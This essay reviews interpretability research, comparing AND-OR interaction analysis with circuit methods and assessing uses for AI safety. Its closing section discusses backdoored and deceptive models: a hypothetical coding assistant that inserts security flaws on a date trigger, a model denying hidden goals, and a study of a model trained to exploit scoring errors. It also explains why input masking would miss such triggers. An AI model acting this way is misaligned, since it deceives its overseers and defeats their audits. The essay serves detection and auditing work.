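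Recent work on sparse autoencoders suggests that this step matters a great deal. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the score of the correct answer. One used gradients, and the other used probes, which are linear classifiers or regressions broadly like Cheng's. Across four language models, the probes predicted the right sign in 17–35% of cases and the gradients in 91–97%. Some of the probes' failures may come from features that were inactive at the one word position the probes read, because the probes predict no change for those features. The percentages don't carry over to Cheng's classifiers, which read whole layers rather than single features, but for them too, being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

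### Several circuits can fit one network

Circuits can also leave a network's mechanism uncertain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, making about 45,500 explanations in all.

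They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each candidate causally, by changing internal states and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings onto the network's neurons.

More neurons made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over from these tiny networks to large language models, though they think anyone who expects it to vanish should explain why. They also describe a pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't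 have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

The first result depends partly on a lenient test, since a circuit that can compute XOR alone may be a spare copy, or may work only because the rest of the network has been removed. The completeness measure would detect some of these cases, because removing a spare copy leaves the behaviour intact. Further experiments on internal units can therefore rule out some circuits, but masking inputs cannot distinguish two networks that agree on every input. The AND formula gives a unique answer for XOR, with an effect of 1 for each input and −2 for the pair, but it gives the same answer for every network that computes XOR.

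The features in a circuit may be artefacts of the method that found them. Researchers normally can't check this because they don't know a model's true units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made this check possible by training a small language model on children's stories. They allowed only eight of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at once. Each active neuron adds a known vector to the layer's output, and a sparse autoencoder should recover those vectors.

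The sparse autoencoder recovered the true vectors poorly. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match, yet the autoencoder reconstructed the layer's output with a normalised error of only 0.038. A close numerical fit is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right parts, just as it is weak evidence for interactions. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached a similarity of 0.709. Arora and colleagues avoid learned features by using the model's own neurons, but then have to deal with neurons that respond to unrelated things.

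### The definition of mechanistic interpretability

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field as one whose explanations must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, not a larger system that adds search tools or a method for choosing words from the network's probabilities. Interactions and circuits both qualify, since each explains a score the network produces.

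In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an "ontic" explanation refers to real entities within the model. Neurons are such entities. Sparse autoencoder features qualify only if they match something the network computes with, which the results of Korznikov and colleagues put in doubt. Interactions don't qualify, because they consist of input variables and differences between outputs. The layer-wise version comes closer because it uses real activations, but it relies on a classifier that the researchers added to read them.

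A causal-mechanistic explanation follows every step from cause to effect. Interactions are causal in the limited sense that masking changes the output, but they don't describe the steps in between. Circuits are meant to describe those steps, though current ones do so incompletely. For instance, Arora and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed when they trace influence, so the trace doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. *Mechanistic?* (2024) notes that some researchers require a complete pathway from input to output, and the 23 neurons in the Dallas example would hardly meet that requirement.

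The last condition, falsifiability, requires testable predictions. Universal matching can't be tested because it holds for any set of outputs. But the theory as a whole is falsifiable, because its claims that interactions are sparse and that they recur on new inputs could be false. Circuits yield predictions about the effects of internal changes, and these sometimes fail. Rescaling the "state" neurons left the top answer unchanged, which counts against the idea that this group decides the answer.

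By this definition, interactions are not mechanistic interpretability, and circuits qualify to the extent that their units are real and their chains complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard other kinds of interpretability as useless, but they distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. Almost all the tests that Zhang's group has published measure behavioural faithfulness.

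### Interactions among internal features

The variables in the interaction formula don't have to be words. If they include an internal unit, the formula can distinguish the two toy networks, even though both give the same outputs for the same inputs. The ReLU unit becomes a third variable, u, which is either present or removed. Network A then has one interaction, an effect of 1 for x1, x2 and u together. Network B has three: 1 for x2, −1 for x2 with u, and 1 for x1, x2 and u together. The negative effect correctly reflects that the unit cancels x2.

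Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did something similar in real language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active sparse autoencoder features at one layer and removed different subsets, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, used 256 to estimate the effects of single features and pairs, and tested the predictions on the other 128.

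They repeated this for six behaviours in each of three models. Single-feature effects predicted most of the variation, leaving a median of 1.5% to 8.2% unexplained in the 18 settings. Adding pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. In every setting, interactions between the learned features were weaker than those between randomly rotated versions of the same features. This suggests that sparse autoencoders pick out fairly natural units, even if they don't recover the true ones exactly.

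Pairs mattered more in a test of steering, in which researchers add features to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues used 16 features from 16 different layers and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The features' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. Testing each feature separately would therefore be a poor way to predict what they do in combination.

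The study only partly combines the two approaches. It measures interactions by intervening inside the model, which Zhang's method doesn't do. But it treats everything after the chosen layer as a black box and doesn't trace how one feature affects the next, so it doesn't produce a circuit. It also doesn't use AND-OR interactions, and the three papers by Zhang that it cites are older and cover other methods. A fuller combination would apply the formula to the units of a traced circuit and check whether the strong interactions match the circuit's connections.

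The table compares the two approaches as researchers usually apply them.

| | AND-OR interactions | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | Sets of input variables, such as words | Connected neurons or learned features |
| Access needed | Output scores on masked inputs | Internal activations, usually with gradients |
| Kind of intervention | Masking parts of the input | Removing or rescaling internal units |
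| Test of faithfulness | A few interactions reproduce the outputs on all masked states | The circuit alone preserves the behaviour, and removing it destroys the behaviour |
| Scope | One input, usually with about ten variables | One prompt or a family of similar prompts |
| Main weakness | Different mechanisms can have identical interactions | Several circuits can fit one behaviour, and learned features may be artefacts |

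## What could the theory contribute to AI safety?

Zhang's published arguments for the theory's value to safety are mostly about trust. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues, including Zhang, argue that a model that answers accurately may still be unreliable in high-stakes work, because it may reach its answers through faulty patterns. They add that such patterns could lead a legal model to favour one of several acceptable judgments, a choice that belongs to the judge. In the longer term, Lou and colleagues, also including Zhang, hope to compare and calibrate language models' inference patterns directly, much as people correct their reasoning by comparing it with other people's, instead of training the models mostly on the basis of their outputs, as developers do now.

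Deng (2025), who has co-written several papers with Zhang, named better generalisation and defence against adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a network) as uses of the theory in *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Some of the group's work is close to a product. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* mentions applications to trading models and pedestrian detection, and cites the diagnostic platform SymTrustAI. One of Lou's co-authors lists SymTrustAI as an affiliation.

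These statements concern reliability, but many safety researchers worry more about models that pursue hidden aims. Interactions could help researchers check whether a model gets a right answer for the wrong reasons, monitor training, or detect deception, but the published evidence covers only the first two uses.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. They drew 100 cases at random for each of five English and Chinese legal tasks. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases per case, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers labelled each phrase relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading ones, such as those describing another defendant's acts.

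An AND interaction counted as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For OR interactions, the researchers measured the share of relevant phrases. Weighted by strength, more than half of the interactions failed this test, even though the judgments looked correct.

In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly classified Andy's crime as assault. "Slightly injured" raised the score for that answer by 0.47 and "bit" by 0.33. But phrases describing what Bob did also affected the score. "With a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "injuring" by 0.19, while "death" lowered it by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total interaction strength was reliable.

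The model seems to react to violent words without keeping track of who did what. But Bob's three phrases almost cancel, so their combined effect is only 0.08. The reliability ratio uses their absolute values, which add up to 2.16. The phrases might matter in a similar case with a death but no shovel, and the researchers could have tested this by rewriting the story.

The ratio also depends on how many phrases the annotators put in each group. Four of the ten phrases in Andy's case were relevant, so a model that gave every phrase an equal effect, with no interactions between phrases, would score 40%. SaulLM scored only slightly higher. In a robbery case with no forbidden phrases, it scored over 80%. An average over many cases is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a model that treats all phrases equally would score on each.

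The robbery case also shows that the ratio can miss a serious bias. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, but "Not mentioned" when the researchers changed the victim to a volunteer or a programmer, although the crime was the same. Yet the ratios for the judge and volunteer versions were nearly equal, at 81.4% and 84.0%. The effect of one combination, made up of the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", fell from 0.22 to 0.06. The scoring rule classed this combination as reliable both times because it included a relevant phrase.

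Changing one word and reading the answer would have been enough to find this bias. The list of interactions is useful afterwards for choosing which combinations of words to investigate. On this evidence, the method is better for identifying specific possible problems than for grading models.

### Stable answers, unstable interactions

Auditing a model's reasons would be of little use if they changed with the formatting of the question. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* investigates whether this happens in 50 open models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Its authors all work at Tongji University and don't include Zhang, but the work isn't fully independent because its corresponding author, Wen Shen, co-wrote the sparsity theorem paper with him.

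The researchers presented multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, ARC and MMLU, in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They called an interaction unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. When the model's answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions were unstable (60% to 80% in the individual cases they examined).

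They then gave each model a sensitivity score, the average difference between an interaction's two effects divided by their average size. An effect that reverses sign scores 2, the maximum, and one that halves or doubles scores 0.67. The least steady model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. Even the steadiest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, which indicates drastic changes, since a model would score 1.33 if half its effects reversed sign and the other half halved or doubled.

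It isn't clear how much of this instability comes from the models. The researchers varied the threshold for salient interactions from 5% to 20%, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Models with higher sensitivity scores also gave less consistent answers. But neither check measures how much the extracted interactions would vary if the prompt stayed the same. The group's earlier test on BERT showed that this variation can be large.

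Interactions among many words were the least stable, which is also what noise would produce, since it affects them most.

Still, measurement error probably doesn't explain everything. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models were steadier than the base models they came from. Adding a worked example to the prompt also made models steadier. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of one) through only some of their parts, were less steady than ordinary models, even with a similar number of active parameters. The same four results held on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased prompts. A method that produced only noise would be unlikely to give such consistent differences, although some models may have noisier outputs on masked text.

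Whichever explanation is right, a list of interactions from one version of a prompt is weak evidence about another version. A legal audit like Chen's would therefore need to repeat each case in several wordings.

### Monitoring fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of good answers. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracks the interactions in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning. The training data were legal questions, general instructions and Reddit comments labelled by emotion.

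Most of the lost interactions disappeared within about the first 1,000 updates. They usually involved many words, their positive and negative effects cancelled out, and almost none appeared in a second model used for comparison. The surviving interactions were simpler, and in most cases over half of their strength was shared with the second model. Later training added many new interactions that resembled the lost ones, while the gap between training error and test error grew. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that a few examples are enough, and that developers could use interactions to decide when to stop training.

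The claim about a small number of examples doesn't follow from the 1,000 updates. Each update used 64 examples, so 1,000 updates used 64,000. That is more than the roughly 58,000 comments in the whole emotion dataset, and more than four passes through the 15,000 general instructions. The researchers also trained for 30 passes, which gives a model plenty of opportunity to overfit.

The way they sorted the interactions may explain part of the result. An interaction counted as surviving only if it stayed above the threshold at every check. A weak one that dropped below the threshold counted as removed, and if it came back, it counted as new. Random drift would therefore leave the strong interactions in the surviving group and put weak, cancelling ones in the other two. The timing is the more convincing part of the study, because drift wouldn't explain why most new interactions appeared late,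 or why their growth followed the gap between training and test errors.

Another experiment tested how well each group of interactions predicts the correct answer on its own. The surviving interactions and the few that emerged early gave lower errors than the others. This result adds little, because a group whose effects cancel has a total near zero and can't favour any answer.

Developers already monitor errors on test data, which takes much less computation than extracting interactions. The extra computation would be justified only if interactions revealed problems earlier or revealed ones that the test error misses. The study doesn't compare the two as ways to decide when to stop training. It also analyses only the first token of each answer, which may be enough for an emotion label but reveals little about a long response to an instruction. The study doesn't examine whether fine-tuning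 made any model more or less safe.

### Are shared or simple interactions more reliable?

In both the fine-tuning study and the work of Lou and colleagues, an interaction counts as more trustworthy if a second model also has it or if it involves few words. Lou and colleagues compared 15 open models on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. Shared interactions tended to involve fewer words than unshared ones, and the more advanced models shared more interactions with each other. The researchers suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of stable patterns.

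Part of that agreement comes from the study's design. For each pair of models, the researchers explained the token that ranked highest in the models' combined predictions. They therefore compared the models' reasons for predictions they largely agreed on, and left out the disagreements an auditor would most want to understand. Some of the models are also related. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B started as a Llama model.

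Agreement between two models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Models trained on similar text can pick up the same stereotypes and false beliefs. The problem is worse in the fine-tuning study, where the second model learned from the same dataset. If the people labelling the Reddit comments had mistaken sarcasm for joy, both models could have learned the error, and the resulting interaction would count as generalisable.

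The legal study contains an example of a shared error. In Andy's case, "death" on its own lowered the score of the correct charge by 1.04 in SaulLM and by 0.43 in BAI-Law. The models processed the case in different languages and scored slightly different charges, so this isn't an exact match under Lou's definition. But the same single phrase lowered the score in both models, and the legal experts considered this effect wrong.

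Simplicity has a similar problem, because a simple interaction can be stable while ignoring a crucial word. The prompt-sensitivity study includes the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with dogs as the correct answer. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt barely moved the effect of "lay" and "eggs" together, which ignores the negation, from 0.62 to 0.61. The effect of the four-word interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which combines the negation with the right animal, dropped from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

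Some correct rules require interactions among even more inputs. Suppose a contract is valid only if it meets five conditions, one of which is consent. A model that applies this rule correctly has one interaction among all five conditions. A model that instead adds 0.2 for each condition met has five simple interactions, each involving one condition, but it gives a score of 0.8 to an invalid contract that lacks only consent.

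Zhang's papers disagree on whether simple interactions are a sign of reliability. Lou and colleagues and the fine-tuning study treat them as one, citing earlier work in which simple interactions were more robust to noise and generalised better. Chen and colleagues also found that legal models relied mainly on simple interactions, but concluded that the models were guessing from local words, much like a method that ignores word order. They argue that this challenges the belief that language models can reason in long chains. However, their formula scores only the words of the judgment, so it doesn't test any reasoning a model might write out first.

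Each interpretation could be right in some cases. A simple pattern's order and its presence in another model don't show whether it is legitimate for the task, so someone has to check, as the legal experts did.

### Hidden aims and deception

None of these four 2026 studies tests a model with a hidden aim or a secret trigger. The closest experiment by Zhang's group is the older one with recoloured bird photographs, in which the planted shortcut was a colour visible in every picture. Such a shortcut is much easier to find than something a model does only rarely.

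Suppose a coding assistant inserts a security flaw only when the prompt mentions a certain date. Masking only removes words from a prompt, so if the prompt doesn't contain the date, none of its masked states do either. The assistant may give the same outputs as an honest one on all of these states. The two would then have identical interactions, as the two toy networks did.

If the date is in the prompt and among the chosen words, it should strongly affect the score of the flawed code. This could help an investigator find the cause of bad behaviour they have already seen, but it doesn't help them discover the behaviour.

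The investigator also has to choose which output to explain. If a model answers "No" when asked whether it has hidden goals, the interactions show which words in the question made "No" more likely. An honest model and a lying one could have the same interactions, since both would answer "No" to the same question.

The method is also harder to apply to long outputs. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a single token may not capture reasoning over several steps, though they think researchers could extend the method across successive tokens. Explaining every token in an agent's 10,000-token record, with ten input variables, would take about ten million runs of the model. The relevant variables would also keep changing as the agent read files and added its own text. Chen and colleagues instead add up the scores of all the words in a judgment, but for an agent this would measure the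 likelihood of one exact wording, when the agent could carry out the same plan in many other words.

Researchers who can look inside a model have had some success in finding aims planted in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. Interactions are best suited to that team's situation, because computing them requires only the model's output scores.

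The result doesn't show that internal methods were necessary, since the successful teams also had the training data. The researchers had planted the aim themselves, and it affected many ordinary answers, so the teams didn't have to find a rare trigger.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that simple linear probes on a model's activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. Linear probes also use a model's internals, so the result doesn't count against internal methods in general. But linear probes need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect, and developers don't have such examples for an aim they don't know the model has.
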